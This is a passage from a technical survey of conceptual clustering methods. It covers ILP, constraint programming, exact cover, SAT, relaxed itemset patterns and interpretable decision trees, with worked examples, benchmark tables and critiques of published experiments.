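ILP solvers avoid checking most combinations by using branch and bound. They first drop the requirement that the variables be whole numbers, which makes the problem much easier to solve. In the small dataset, for example, every transaction falls under exactly two of the itemsets {A}, {B}, {C}, {E} and {C, F, G, H}. Setting each of their variables to one half satisfies all eleven transaction equations with a total of only 2.5 clusters.

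The best fractional score is a limit that no partition can beat, but a fractional solution isn't itself a clustering. The solver therefore splits the problem in two, for instance by setting x({A}) to 1 in one branch and to 0 in the other, and calculates a new limit for each. It abandons a branch once the branch's limit is no better than the score of the best partition found so far. When no branches remain, the best partition found is optimal.

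### Solving times and heuristic rivals

Ouali and colleagues tested their method, with a 24-hour time limit, on nine datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine learning research. The table gives times for six of these datasets when the solver maximised total length and could choose any K from 3 to 10.

| Dataset | Closed itemsets | Time to list them | Time to choose the partition |
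|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo-1 | 4,567 | 0.1 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Soybean | 31,759 | 0.7 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe | 42,711 | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Mushroom | 221,524 | 17 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| Anneal | 1,805,193 | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Hepatitis | 3,788,341 | 1.9 minutes | 5.8 hours |

Running time depends on how the candidates overlap as well as how many there are. Tic-tac-toe, which has no partition with K = 4, took longer than Mushroom even though it had only about a fifth as many candidates.

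Tic-tac-toe was still difficult when Ben Hassine and Jabbour used the same ILP model in 2026, with K = 2, a one-hour limit and candidates that allow one missing item. The solver took about four minutes on Vote, which had 280,179 candidates, but found no optimal solution for Tic-tac-toe, which had only 786.

Ouali and colleagues also compared their method with two heuristics, which are faster but don't guarantee the best answer. CDKMeans mines closed itemsets and then groups them with k-means. Cluster mining groups the transactions first and then learns rules that describe the groups. Both depend on random starting points, so Ouali and colleagues ran each 100 times and looked for the most frequent clustering.

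In some cases the 100 runs of CDKMeans produced 100 different clusterings. When it used all the closed itemsets, it usually put everything into one or two clusters, whatever the value of K. It sometimes produced a description with no transactions assigned to it. The typical results of cluster mining never covered all the transactions, and its clusters often overlapped.

These findings show why an analyst who needs a strict partition should prefer an exact method if it finishes in time. They are weaker evidence that the heuristics find poor groups. Cluster mining scored worse on similarity within clusters and difference between them, but Ouali and colleagues sum both measures over pairs of transactions, so leaving transactions out lowers the score. When they let the ILP model leave out a similar number of transactions, its results were close to those of cluster mining.

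### Constraint programming

Constraint programming is another exact approach. The user states which combinations of values are acceptable, and a solver alternates between trying a value and deducing its consequences. Suppose a solver searching for a closed itemset in the small dataset has selected B and G. Every transaction with both also has E, so the solver must add E. Maamar and colleagues use rules of this kind to remove impossible values early.

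Guns and colleagues search for the descriptions and the partition at the same time, without listing closed itemsets first. Their model has a yes-or-no variable for every item in each of the K descriptions, and other variables for the transactions each description covers. With eight items and K = 3, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to fill in the descriptions, compared with 816 ways to choose three of the 18 closed itemsets. The same partition can appear with its clusters in a different order, so Guns and colleagues add a rule that fixes the order.

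They found that the number of valid partitions and the time needed to list them rose exponentially with K. For K = 3, the partitions commonly had one large cluster, one medium-sized cluster and one with a single transaction. To get more balanced clusters, they tried maximising the size of the smallest cluster and minimising the gap between the largest and smallest. The two scores nearly always gave the same solutions, but maximising the smallest cluster remained practical for higher values of K. Once the solver has found a partition whose smallest cluster has 20 members, it can discard any description that covers fewer than 20, whereas a limit on the gap doesn't rule out any single description.

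Ouali and colleagues compared their ILP model with this constraint programming approach. For K = 3, the constraint solver was faster on most datasets. From K = 4, the ILP model was several orders of magnitude faster, and above K = 5 the constraint solver found no solution within 24 hours. Neither method solved the Audiology dataset, which has about a million closed itemsets.

### Solving it as exact cover

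The slow results don't rule out constraint programming, because it can also start from a list of closed itemsets. Chabert and Solnon do this with a constraint designed for exact cover, based on an algorithm by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The algorithm picks the transaction with the fewest available candidates, tries each candidate in turn and removes everything that overlaps with it. In the small dataset, it starts with t1, which has three candidates:

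- {A} covers t1 to t4. Only {B, E, G} can now cover t5 and t6, and only {C} covers exactly the remaining five transactions.
- {B} covers t1, t5 and t6. Either {A, E} or {A, E, G} can then cover t3 and t4. {A, E} leaves t7 to t11 for {C}, but no single itemset covers what {A, E, G} leaves.
- {A, B, D} covers only t1. Four itemsets could cover t2, but only {E} leaves a group that one more itemset can complete, namely t11 on its own.

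These steps find all three partitions and show that there are no others with K = 3. Knuth's implementation stores the candidates in linked lists, a technique known as Dancing Links, so the program can quickly remove a candidate and put it back when it abandons a guess.

Chabert and Solnon add a way to look further ahead. Suppose every remaining candidate that covers t7 also covers t8. A candidate that covers t8 but not t7 is then useless, because choosing it would leave no way to cover t7.

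They compared their solver with the ILP model on 216 problems, using six datasets, K from 2 to 10 and four scores, with a 1,000-second limit. Their solver finished 194 problems and the ILP model finished 187. A constraint model that doesn't list closed itemsets in advance finished only 147, but it was clearly the fastest on two of the scores, both based on distances between transactions.

All four scores depend on the worst cluster, such as the one with the fewest members or the shortest description, so they fit the ILP model less neatly than a sum over clusters does. Chabert and Solnon note that specialised ILP methods can handle sums with up to 500,000 candidates, but can't easily be adapted to these scores. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that ILP is the weaker choice for total length or diversity.

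### SAT solvers

A third option is a SAT solver, which looks for true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Each candidate has a variable that is true if the candidate is selected. For t1, the conditions are that at least one of {A}, {B} and {A, B, D} is selected, and that no two of them are. This simple version needs a condition for every pair of candidates, which makes 499,500 for a transaction with 1,000 candidates. Other versions add helper variables to reduce the number.

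A basic SAT solver finds an acceptable partition without searching for the best one. Ouali and colleagues criticised an earlier SAT method for this, and the method also scaled poorly to larger data. Chabert and Solnon tested a SAT solver on listing every exact cover, a task that needs no score. On problems with about 50 million solutions, the SAT solver took four hours on average. Their own solver took eight minutes, and a dedicated program using Dancing Links took just over two minutes.

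*On the discovery of conceptual clustering models through pattern mining* (2024) uses a SAT solver to list candidate descriptions, then an ILP solver to choose the partition.

### Letting the solver choose K

Analysts often don't know how many clusters to ask for. In the ILP model, they can replace the equation that fixes the number of clusters, K, with a minimum and a maximum. Ouali and colleagues found this faster than fixing K on six of the nine datasets. The Hepatitis dataset, for example, took 5.8 hours instead of 11.1.

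However, the solver's choice of K may only reflect the score being optimised. When Ouali and colleagues maximised total length with K between 3 and 10, the solver chose K = 10 on all nine datasets. The small dataset shows why, because the best of its 34 conceptual clusterings by both total length (22) and diversity (0) is the one with K = 7, which only groups identical transactions.

Scoring a partition by its worst cluster can push the number of clusters, K, up or down. Chabert and Solnon found that maximising the length of the shortest description usually gave nearly as many clusters as objects, whereas maximising the size of the smallest cluster usually gave close to two clusters. Leaving K free is therefore useful only with a score that balances these tendencies, or with limits that the analyst would accept anyway.

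One alternative is to optimise two scores and discard any partition if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The remaining partitions form the Pareto front. If the scores are the size of the smallest cluster and the length of the shortest description, the front for the small dataset contains two partitions. The partition described by {B}, {C} and {A, E} has at least three members per cluster, but its shortest description has one item. The partition with K = 7 has at least three items per description, but some of its clusters have one member.

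For the same two scores, Chabert and Solnon found 13 such partitions of the 101 zoo animals in about a second. They couldn't complete the front for Soybean or Hepatitis within an hour. They applied their work to business software, looking for reusable parts in existing customer configurations. A short list of alternatives may suit this kind of work better than a single optimum, because an expert can compare the descriptions before deciding how many parts the catalogue should have.

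### Adding what the analyst knows

An analyst who knows that two transactions belong in the same cluster can state this as a must-link constraint, or as a cannot-link constraint if they belong in different clusters. Ouali and colleagues apply both kinds before the solver starts. They delete every candidate itemset that covers only one transaction of a must-link pair or both transactions of a cannot-link pair.

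Requiring t1 and t2 to be together, for example, removes six of the 18 candidates and leaves {A} as the only one that covers either transaction. The only possible partition with K = 3 is then {A}, {C} and {B, E, G}. Requiring t9 and t11 to be apart removes {C} and {C, H}, which leaves only the partition with clusters of 1, 1 and 9 transactions. A single constraint can change the result as much as a different score does.

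Deleting candidates makes the solver's problem smaller but can leave it with no solution. The transactions t1 and t11 have no items in common, so no itemset can satisfy a must-link constraint between them. A distance-based method could still put them in the same cluster.

*A review on declarative approaches for constrained clustering* lists finding a global optimum and combining different kinds of constraints as main advantages of ILP, constraint programming and SAT. The analyst can add or change a requirement without designing a new clustering algorithm.

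### Leaving objects out or sharing them

Exact methods don't have to produce a strict partition. In what Ouali and colleagues call soft clustering, the analyst may set a minimum number of transactions to cover, a maximum number of clusters that each transaction can belong to, or both. The model needs one more yes-or-no variable per transaction, y(t), which is 1 if any selected itemset covers t. If c(t) is the number of selected itemsets that cover t, and m is the maximum, the equation for t becomes

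y(t) ≤ c(t) ≤ m × y(t).

A further constraint requires the sum of y(t) to be at least the chosen minimum. When m = 1 and the minimum equals the number of transactions, the problem reduces to the strict one.

In the small dataset, leaving out t1 and t2 allows the descriptions {C, F, G, H}, {C, E, H} and {E, G}, which cover one, two and six transactions. Their total length is 9, compared with 8 for the best strict partition, and diversity falls from 18 to 6. Part of that fall is artificial, because transactions without a cluster add nothing to diversity. A solver that minimises diversity will therefore tend to leave out the objects hardest to describe, and the analyst should check which ones it left out.

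Tiling allows clusters to overlap and doesn't require every object to have a cluster. A tile is an itemset together with its cover, seen as a block of "yes" cells in the table of transactions and items. Its area is its number of items multiplied by its number of transactions. The largest tile in the small dataset is {E, G}, which has 2 × 6 = 12 of the table's 34 "yes" cells. The goal is to choose K tiles that cover as many of these cells as possible, counting any shared cell once. In a strict partition no cells are shared, so maximising the area is the same as minimising diversity.

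Guns and colleagues found exact tiling impractical with their constraint model. Within six hours, the model could find the best set of at most two or three tiles on the six datasets they report. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the tile that covers the most new cells, always finished within ten seconds. It matched the best possible area on three datasets and came within 3 per cent on the others. With such a small difference, exact tiling is hard to justify unless the analyst needs proof that the result is optimal.

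Mishra, Ron and Swaminathan (2004), in *A New Conceptual Clustering Framework*, give up more exactness for speed. They connect conceptual clustering to the maximum edge biclique problem, which in this setting amounts to finding the tile with the largest area. Their randomised algorithms find a collection of approximate descriptions in sublinear time, without having to read every transaction. This suits very large datasets, where even listing the closed itemsets may take too long. But because the descriptions are approximate, they can't serve as exact membership rules for a strict partition.

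## Descriptions that allow missing items

A description that allows exceptions can still be an exact test of membership if it states how many it allows. One such test is "has at least three of fever, cough, headache and fatigue". It picks out one of the two groups of patients in the earlier example, which no itemset could describe.

Ben Hassine, Jabbour and colleagues built a clustering method on such descriptions in *On the Discovery of Conceptual Clustering Models* (2024). They start from eight transactions with the same structure as the eight patients.

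| First group | Second group |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | f, g, h |
| a, b, d | e, g, h |
| a, c, d | e, f, h |
| b, c, d | e, f, g |

Again, no itemset covers either group. But each transaction in the first group contains all but one of the items {a, b, c, d}, and each one in the second contains all but one of {e, f, g, h}. If a transaction may lack one item and still count as covered, these two patterns divide the data into the two groups.

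### What a relaxed pattern means

Let r be the number of items that a transaction may lack. The relaxed cover of a pattern P is

coverᵣ(P) = {t ∈ D : |P \ t| ≤ r and P ∩ t ≠ ∅},

where P \ t is the set of items in P that t lacks. The second condition requires at least one match. Without it, any pattern with r items or fewer would cover the whole dataset. With r = 0, the definition gives the ordinary cover.

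To match a pattern of n items, a transaction therefore needs at least n − r of them, and never fewer than one.

| Pattern | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | a | a | a |
| {a, b} | a and b | a or b | a or b |
| {a, b, c} | all three | at least two | at least one |
| {a, b, c, d} | all four | at least three | at least two |

Allowing the same number of missing items affects short patterns much more than long ones. With r = 1, a pattern of 13 items still requires 12 of them, but a pattern of two items requires only one. Someone who sees a cluster labeled {fever, cough} will probably assume that every patient in it has both symptoms, when some may have only one. Software that reports relaxed patterns should therefore print how many of the items are required next to each pattern.

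Relaxation also means that adding an item can enlarge the cover, which never happens when every item is required. With r = 1, {fever} covers patients with a fever, while {fever, cough} covers patients with a fever, a cough or both.

The "or" is sometimes useful because it lets a pattern list alternative values, as Michalski and Stepp's selectors could. With r = 1, the pattern {red, blue, block} means "a block that is red or blue", as long as no object has both colours. But the analyst sets r once for all the descriptions, so {red, block} means "an object that is red or is a block".

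Researchers who look for itemsets in noisy data had the same idea long before it was used in clustering. They call such patterns fault-tolerant. *A pattern-growth approach for mining maximal fault-tolerant frequent itemsets* (Bashir, 2026) traces them to a 2001 paper by Pei, Tung and Han. In its example of nine shopping carts, no cart contains all four items in {laptop, mouse, headphones, keyboard}, but three carts each contain three of them, which suggests that customers buy the four as a bundle. Bashir recommends a small r, the number of items a transaction may lack, for fairly clean data. As r approaches the length of the pattern, almost any transaction with one of the items qualifies, so the pattern does little to distinguish between transactions.

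Borgelt (2012), in *Frequent item set mining*, describes two alternatives to allowing a fixed number of missing items. One is to allow a fixed fraction. If a transaction must have at least 75 per cent of the items, a pattern of four items requires three, but a pattern of two requires both, whereas allowing one missing item would let either item match the pattern of two. However, adding an item to a pattern can make it cover transactions it missed before, which makes the search harder. A transaction with a, b and d has only two thirds of {a, b, c}, but it has three quarters of {a, b, c, d}.

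The other option is to reduce a transaction's weight for each missing item, so that incomplete transactions add less to the pattern's support. This works well for measuring how common a pattern is, but to decide which transactions belong to a cluster, the analyst would also have to set a minimum weight.

### Listing the relaxed patterns

LCM, the algorithm that Ouali and colleagues use to list candidates, finds only exact closed itemsets. Ben Hassine and colleagues list relaxed patterns with a SAT solver instead. They use an encoding that Jabbour, Raddaoui and Sais (2023), in *A Symbolic Approach to Computing Disjunctive Association Rules from Data*, had developed for association rules. It has one true-or-false variable per item, for whether the pattern contains the item, and one per transaction, for whether the pattern covers the transaction. Four constraints connect them:

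1. The pattern covers a transaction exactly when the transaction lacks at most r of the pattern's items.
2. The pattern covers at least a chosen share of the transactions (the minimum support).
3. The pattern is closed. For every item outside it, some covered transaction lacks that item and already lacks r items of the pattern, so adding the item would remove the transaction from the cover.
4. Every item in the pattern occurs in at least a chosen number of the covered transactions.

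Ben Hassine and colleagues' printed formula for the third constraint refers to covered transactions that contain the outside item. This is probably a misprint, since adding an item can't exclude a transaction that has it. Jabbour (2025) gives a version that refers to transactions without the item in *A Symbolic Approach for Extracting Disjunctive Patterns from Data*.

The fourth constraint prevents descriptions that mention items no member has. In the eleven-transaction dataset, t5 and t6 both consist of B, E and G. With r = 1, the pattern {B, D, E, G} covers exactly these two transactions, although neither has D.

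Every solution to the constraints is one closed relaxed pattern, and the solver lists them all. There are usually many more closed relaxed patterns than exact closed itemsets. Ben Hassine and colleagues used a minimum support of 10 per cent on the 148 transactions of the Lymph dataset, and found 51,862 exact closed itemsets and 3,605,378 relaxed patterns with r = 1. They didn't try larger values of r, to avoid getting too many patterns.

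Allowing missing items also makes some simple questions hard. The longest exact itemset that covers every transaction is the set of items they all share. Jabbour, Raddaoui and Sais prove that when transactions may lack some of a pattern's items, deciding whether a pattern of at least a given length covers the whole dataset is NP-complete.

### Where the extra solutions come from

Ben Hassine and colleagues then compared exact and relaxed patterns as candidates for a partition. They used an ILP solver to search for the best partition of each of seven datasets for every K from 3 to 30, with a seven-hour limit. The table shows the number of K values, out of 28, for which the solver found an optimal solution when the minimum support was 10 per cent.

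| Dataset | Exact closed itemsets | Values of K solved | Relaxed patterns (r = 1) | Values of K solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph | 51,862 | 8 | 3,605,378 | 27 |
| Mushroom | 3,287 | 6 | 128,962 | 27 |
| Primary-Tumor | 32,183 | 7 | 256,991 | 27 |
| Soybean | 2,907 | 6 | 69,191 | 27 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 191 | 2 | 4,479 | 28 |
| Vote | 37,399 | 3 | 280,386 | 28 |
| Zoo-1 | 3,291 | 7 | 92,711 | 28 |

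Ben Hassine and colleagues conclude that relaxing the patterns makes a solution more likely to exist. Their settings suggest a different explanation, which they don't discuss.

The minimum support already limits how many clusters exact itemsets can form. If every cluster must contain at least 10 per cent of the transactions, there can be at most ten clusters. That leaves eight values of K, from 3 to 10, and the solver found solutions for eight on Lymph. At 20 per cent there can be at most five clusters, which leaves three values of K, and the solver found solutions for at most two. At 30 per cent only K = 3 is left, and the solver found solutions for at most that one value. At 40 per cent there can be at most two clusters, so no values of K are left and the solver found no solutions.

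Exact itemsets don't need a minimum support, though. When Ben Hassine and colleagues removed it, the solver found a partition with K = 30 on all seven datasets except Mushroom. Their conclusion that exact closed itemsets fail for large K is therefore true only of itemsets with a high minimum support.

Relaxed patterns avoid the limit because of how the ILP model assigns transactions. The model has its own allowance for missing items. Ben Hassine and colleagues require this allowance to be smaller than r, because relaxed covers overlap so much that assigning each transaction to exactly one pattern can be difficult. With r = 1, the allowance must be 0, so a pattern can count transactions that lack an item toward the minimum support, but its cluster contains only transactions that have every item. In the example with eight transactions, {a, b, c, d} and {e, f, g, h} would both get empty clusters.

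If a cluster consists of all the transactions that contain a pattern in full, some exact closed itemset describes the same cluster. Exact itemsets can therefore describe every grouping these experiments could produce. The relaxed patterns only admit clusters below the minimum support, including empty ones.

Empty clusters make it easy to reach any K. With r = 1, for example, the pattern {cross in the top-left square, nought in the top-left square} covers every tic-tac-toe board with either mark in that square, so it can easily reach the minimum support. No board has both marks, so the pattern's cluster is empty, and the solver can add it to any partition to raise K by one.

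The published results imply that this happened. Ouali and colleagues found that the tic-tac-toe boards have no conceptual clustering with K = 4, yet Ben Hassine and colleagues report solutions for all 28 values of K, including 4. Under their settings, at least one of those four clusters must be empty. For every dataset and every minimum support, relaxed patterns gave solutions for 27 values of K, for all 28 or for none, which is also what one would expect if the solver can extend a small partition to any size.

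The score, which is the total number of transactions that the chosen patterns cover, also has a problem. If it counts the transactions assigned to each cluster, each transaction counts exactly once, so every partition has the same score and is optimal.

If it counts relaxed covers, the scores can differ, but not in a way that clearly favours better clusters. For the eleven-transaction dataset, the three partitions with K = 3 get these scores:

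| Descriptions | Transactions assigned | Total of the relaxed covers (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H}, {E} | 11 | 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 |
| {A}, {C}, {B, E, G} | 11 | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| {B}, {C}, {A, E} | 11 | 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 |

The partition with {A, E} gets the highest total because ten transactions contain A or E, although only three belong to that cluster. Empty clusters would also raise the total. The paper's wording allows either way of counting.

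Ben Hassine and colleagues also tested a model in which clusters may overlap, with a limit of two to five clusters per transaction. Relaxed patterns gave solutions for all 28 values of K on every dataset. Exact itemsets gave solutions for fewer values on Lymph, Mushroom and Tic-tac-toe, and never for more than two on Mushroom. The missing results probably reflect the time limit, because the model lets transactions go without a cluster, so K itemsets that each describe a different transaction would satisfy it. The exact itemsets also had no minimum support in this test, which left the solver with 42,711 candidates for Tic-tac-toe, compared with 4,479 relaxed patterns.

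### Different patterns with the same cover

In 2026, Ben Hassine and Jabbour described an ILP model in which the clusters are the relaxed covers themselves. The model maximises the total number of items in the descriptions and can find the two natural groups in the eight-transaction example. They tested it with K = 2 and r = 1.

For Vote, the solver chose one pattern with two items and one with three, so every transaction has either at least one of the two items or at least two of the three, but never both. For Primary-Tumor, the conditions are "at least one of two" and "at least three of four". The Lymph patterns are longer, with four and 13 items, so they are closer to ordinary itemsets.

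The study's main subject is redundancy. Unlike exact closed itemsets, different relaxed patterns can have the same cover. Ben Hassine and Jabbour give this example:

| Transaction | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, e |
| 2 | a, b, c, f |
| 3 | a, b, c, g |
| 4 | a, h, i |
| 5 | a, h, i, j |

With r = 1, the patterns {a, b, c, e}, {a, b, c, f} and {a, b, c, g} all cover transactions 1 to 3 and no others. Each of these transactions has a, b and c, so it can lack the fourth item and still be covered.

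They also give a general formula. Suppose that at least three transactions form a cluster and share some items, and that each of their other items occurs in only one of them. If there are s of these other items, the number of patterns with this cover is

s! / (r! × (s − r)!),

because each pattern consists of all the shared items and any r of the others. In the example, s = 3 and r = 1, which gives three patterns. A cluster with 50 such items would have 50 descriptions.

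For r = 1, the formula is correct for closed patterns whose items all occur in the cluster. It can fail for larger r. With r = 2, it again gives three patterns for transactions 1 to 3, but it misses {a, b, c, e, f, g}, which has the same cover because each of these transactions lacks exactly two of the pattern's items.

Every duplicate adds a variable to the ILP model without adding a possible cluster. Ben Hassine and Jabbour therefore filter the patterns before solving. Their program sorts the patterns from shortest to longest, computes each one's relaxed cover and keeps only the last pattern it finds for each cover, which is always one of the longest for that cover. Because the score is the total length of the descriptions, this filtering can't lower the best possible score.

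They prefer the longest pattern because it gives more information about the cluster, but very few of the cluster's members may have the extra items. In the example, the three patterns are equally long, so the sorting order determines which one remains. If {a, b, c, e} remains, the description becomes "at least three of a, b, c and e", although only one of the three members has e. "Has a, b and c" would describe the same cluster exactly and more simply.

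The filter removed between 0.07 per cent of the patterns (Vote, with a minimum support of 10 per cent) and 26.67 per cent (Tic-tac-toe, with a minimum support of 40 per cent). The highest figure is less impressive than it looks, because it represents only 4 of 15 patterns.

The Tic-tac-toe reductions may also have a different cause from the one in the example. With a minimum support of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the filter removed 25, 17 and 4 patterns, in each case one fewer than the number of exact closed itemsets in the same data in the 2024 experiments (26, 18 and 5). These itemsets are probably single items that the program treated as having the same cover. The first SAT constraint counts only missing items and doesn't require a match, so with r = 1 it lets a single item cover every board. The formal definition does require a match, so under it a single item covers only the boards that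 have it. If the filter treated the covers as identical, keeping one of these patterns and removing the rest would give exactly the reported reductions.

The next table shows how filtering affected solving time. It leaves out Tic-tac-toe, which the solver couldn't finish in time with or without the filter.

| Dataset | Patterns before filtering | Patterns removed | Time before (seconds) | Time after (seconds) |
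|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph | 91,888 | 6,418 | 50 | 30 |
| Mushroom | 19,712 | 1,536 | 3,133 | 1,144 |
| Primary-Tumor | 45,465 | 215 | 56 | 56 |
| Soybean | 11,900 | 236 | 18 | 17 |
| Vote | 280,386 | 207 | 1,206 | 234 |

The time for Vote fell by about 80 per cent after the filter removed fewer than one pattern in a thousand. Primary-Tumor lost about as many patterns but was hardly any faster, so redundancy alone is unlikely to explain the result for Vote.

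The order of the patterns may matter more. Ben Hassine and colleagues observed in 2024 that the order in which the ILP solver receives the patterns can affect its speed, and the filter sorts them by length. Running the solver on the sorted but unfiltered patterns would separate the effect of sorting from that of filtering. The comparison is also with the 2024 method, whose score and stricter rule for assigning transactions could also have affected the times if the earlier runs kept them.

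### Disjunctive patterns

Jabbour treats relaxed patterns as a kind of disjunctive pattern, which joins several itemsets with "or". The disjunctive form of a relaxed pattern lists each combination of its items that occurs in the transactions it covers. In Jabbour's example dataset of nine transactions, {a, b, c} with r = 1 becomes "b and c, or a and c, or a and b, or all three", and {d, e} becomes "d, or e, or both".

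The converted pattern lists only combinations that occur in the data, so it can be stricter than the relaxed pattern when new objects arrive. Suppose a dataset contains red blocks, blue spheres and green cones. With r = 2, the relaxed pattern {red, blue, block, sphere} requires two of its four items, and it converts to "red and block, or blue and sphere". Both patterns cover the same objects in the data, but a new red sphere would satisfy only the relaxed one.

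This doesn't fully solve the problem that CLUSTER/2 had with such groups. If another cluster contains red spheres, the relaxed pattern covers them too, and its disjunctive form includes "red and sphere". To exclude them, a program would have to search for disjunctions directly instead of deriving them from relaxed patterns.

The disjunctive form can also be long. A pattern of 13 items with r = 1 may expand into 14 alternatives of at least 12 items each, so "at least 12 of these 13" is much easier to read.

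Relaxed patterns can also form the two sides of an association rule. Jabbour, Raddaoui and Sais give the example that customers who buy bread also buy butter or milk. This rule can be reliable even if neither "bread → butter" nor "bread → milk" is.

Seven of Jabbour's nine transactions have d or e, and four of those seven have at least two of a, b and c. With one missing item allowed on each side, the rule {d, e} → {a, b, c} has a confidence of 4/7, or about 57 per cent. As an ordinary rule it has a confidence of 0, because neither of the two transactions with both d and e has all of a, b and c.

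Allowing missing items can greatly increase the number of rules. On a chess dataset with a minimum support of 75 per cent, Jabbour, Raddaoui and Sais found 287,183 ordinary rules in about eight seconds. When they allowed up to four missing items on the right-hand side, the program found more than 85 million rules and took 82 minutes.

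## Descriptions from decision trees, tags and rules fitted after clustering

A relaxed pattern lets its members lack a few items, but it still determines exactly which objects belong to the cluster. Many other methods accept descriptions that are wrong about some objects. An analyst may already have clusters from k-means and want to know what they contain, or may want to group objects by one kind of data and describe the groups by another.

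These methods differ in whether they describe the clusters while forming them or afterwards, and in whether the descriptions use the same features as the clustering.

| | Same features | Different features |
|---|---|---|
| Description found with the clusters | Partitions into itemsets, optimal multi-way trees | Descriptive clustering, candidate clusters filtered by their descriptions, label trees for graphs |
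| Description found afterwards | Threshold trees, rule search, summaries by language models | Tag descriptions |

A description can fail to fit a member of the cluster, or it can fit an outsider. In a strict conceptual clustering, neither error occurs on the data it was built from. With the other methods, a reader needs to know how often each error occurs, because it is easy to avoid only one of them. For example, "has a pulse" is true of every patient in a cluster, but also of every patient outside it.

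### Threshold trees and their price

In a threshold tree, each branching point compares one feature with a number, such as "age at most 40", and each leaf is a cluster. Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), which Moshkovitz, Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds such a tree from a finished k-means or k-medians clustering. (K-medians resembles k-means but minimises distances instead of squared distances.) Argov and Wagner (2025), in *SPEX*, describe the steps:

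1. Put all the objects and all the centroids at the root.
2. Consider every threshold on every feature that separates at least one pair of centroids.
3. Choose the threshold with the fewest mistakes. A mistake is an object that lands on the opposite side from its own centroid.
4. Repeat on each side until every leaf contains exactly one centroid.

The tree therefore has K leaves and K − 1 thresholds.

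Suppose six people report their weekly hours of sport and music. K-means with K = 2 gives these clusters:

| Cluster | Hours of sport and music | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Less active | (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| More active | (2, 5), (5, 2), (5, 5) | (4, 4) |

No threshold on sport or music alone separates the two clusters. Even the best thresholds misclassify one person each. For example, "at most 3.5 hours of sport" is true of all three less active people, but also of one of the three more active people, who has two hours of sport and five of music. The opposite description, "more than 3.5 hours of sport", is true of none of the less active people but false of that same more active person.

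If the analyst keeps the original clusters, these are errors in the descriptions. If the analyst adopts the leaves as the new clusters, the descriptions become exact, but the clusters become less compact. The price of explainability measures this loss:

price = cost of the tree's clustering / lowest cost of any clustering with K clusters.

For the six people, the sum of squared distances rises from 24 to 29.25, so the price is about 1.22.

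Researchers have worked out how high the price can get on the worst possible data. Argov and Wagner list these bounds, which were current in late 2025:

| | K-medians | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for IMM | Proportional to K | Proportional to K² |
| Best known guarantee | About ln K | Proportional to K × ln ln K |

The k-medians bound is tight, so on some datasets no threshold tree does better. It grows slowly, roughly doubling between 10 and 100 clusters. The k-means bound is tight except for the factor ln ln K, so on some datasets the ratio of the best threshold tree's k-means error to that of the best unrestricted clustering must grow at least in proportion to K.

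These bounds limit the cost but not the number of objects that change clusters. An object halfway between two centroids adds almost nothing to the cost if it changes clusters, but the description of its original cluster does not apply to it.

A tree can avoid the loss in clustering quality entirely if its questions combine features. For example, asking whether someone spends at most five hours on sport and music together separates the six people perfectly. Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán showed in 2022 that trees with such questions can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly. But a weighted sum of many features is much harder to read than a threshold on one.

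### Trees for clusterings without centroids

IMM can't start from a clustering that has no centroids. Spectral clustering, for example, groups objects by their links in a graph of near neighbours. It can separate two interlocking crescents, which k-means divides incorrectly.

The usual alternative is to run CART, a standard method for building classification trees, with the cluster labels as the classes. CART chooses the split that leaves the labels on each side least mixed, which can be a poor choice for clusters. Suppose two clusters of 100 objects each lie side by side, and a third cluster of ten lies above them, with five objects on the left and five on the right. A horizontal split followed by a vertical one would separate all three clusters. But the horizontal split leaves the two large clusters mixed, so CART makes the vertical split first and cuts the small cluster in half. A tree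 limited to three leaves then can't separate all three clusters.

Argov and Wagner's method, SPEX, avoids this by linking every pair of objects in the same cluster. For each leaf, it calculates the share of the members' links that lead outside the leaf. It repeatedly makes the split that gives the lowest total of these shares, until the tree has the desired number of leaves. In the example, the horizontal split breaks no links and the vertical split breaks 25, so SPEX starts with the horizontal one.

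The tests used the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the trees matched spectral clusterings. The index compares which pairs of objects two clusterings put in the same cluster. It is 1 if the clusterings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance.

| Dataset | Features | Clusters | SPEX | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 3 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Beans | 16 | 7 | 0.743 | 0.705 |
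| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 0.785 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 512 | 10 | 0.394 | 0.035 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512 | 10 | 0.282 | 0.030 |

Both methods follow the clusterings fairly closely when there are few features. SPEX does far better than CART on the images, but its trees still differ greatly from the original clusters, so the trees' descriptions must often be wrong about those clusters. The descriptions would also be hard to read, because the 512 features are unlabelled numbers from embeddings.

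When the original clustering comes from k-means, Argov and Wagner recommend an improved version of IMM, which generally did better than SPEX. A second version of SPEX needs no original clustering. It links each object to its nearest neighbours and builds the tree from those links, so the leaves are the clusters and the descriptions are exact.

### Choosing the tree and the clusters together

SPEX adds one split at a time and never revises it. Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Clustering via Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees*, instead choose all the leaves at once. Their trees can have more than two branches at each node, so a single question about age can lead to three clusters.

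The method first divides each numeric feature into two to six bands by running k-means on that feature alone. It also allows some wider intervals that join neighbouring bands, so a feature with three bands has five possible intervals. Each combination of conditions on different features is a candidate cluster. The program removes candidates that cover the same objects as another, then calculates the sum of squared distances within each remaining candidate. A solver then selects the set of candidates with the lowest total sum, subject to a maximum number of clusters. The selected clusters may not overlap, and in the experiments they had to cover every object.

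This is very close to the ILP model of Ouali and colleagues, with intervals in place of items and compactness as the score. Suzuki and colleagues present it as a decision-tree method, but the result is a partition in which each cluster has a conjunctive description that is true of all its members and of no other object in the data.

They compared the clusters with known labels, again using the adjusted Rand index. The table shows the results when an automatic measure of cluster separation determined the number of clusters. The last column is for a two-step method that runs k-means and then fits a tree with CART. Depth is the largest number of questions needed to reach a leaf.

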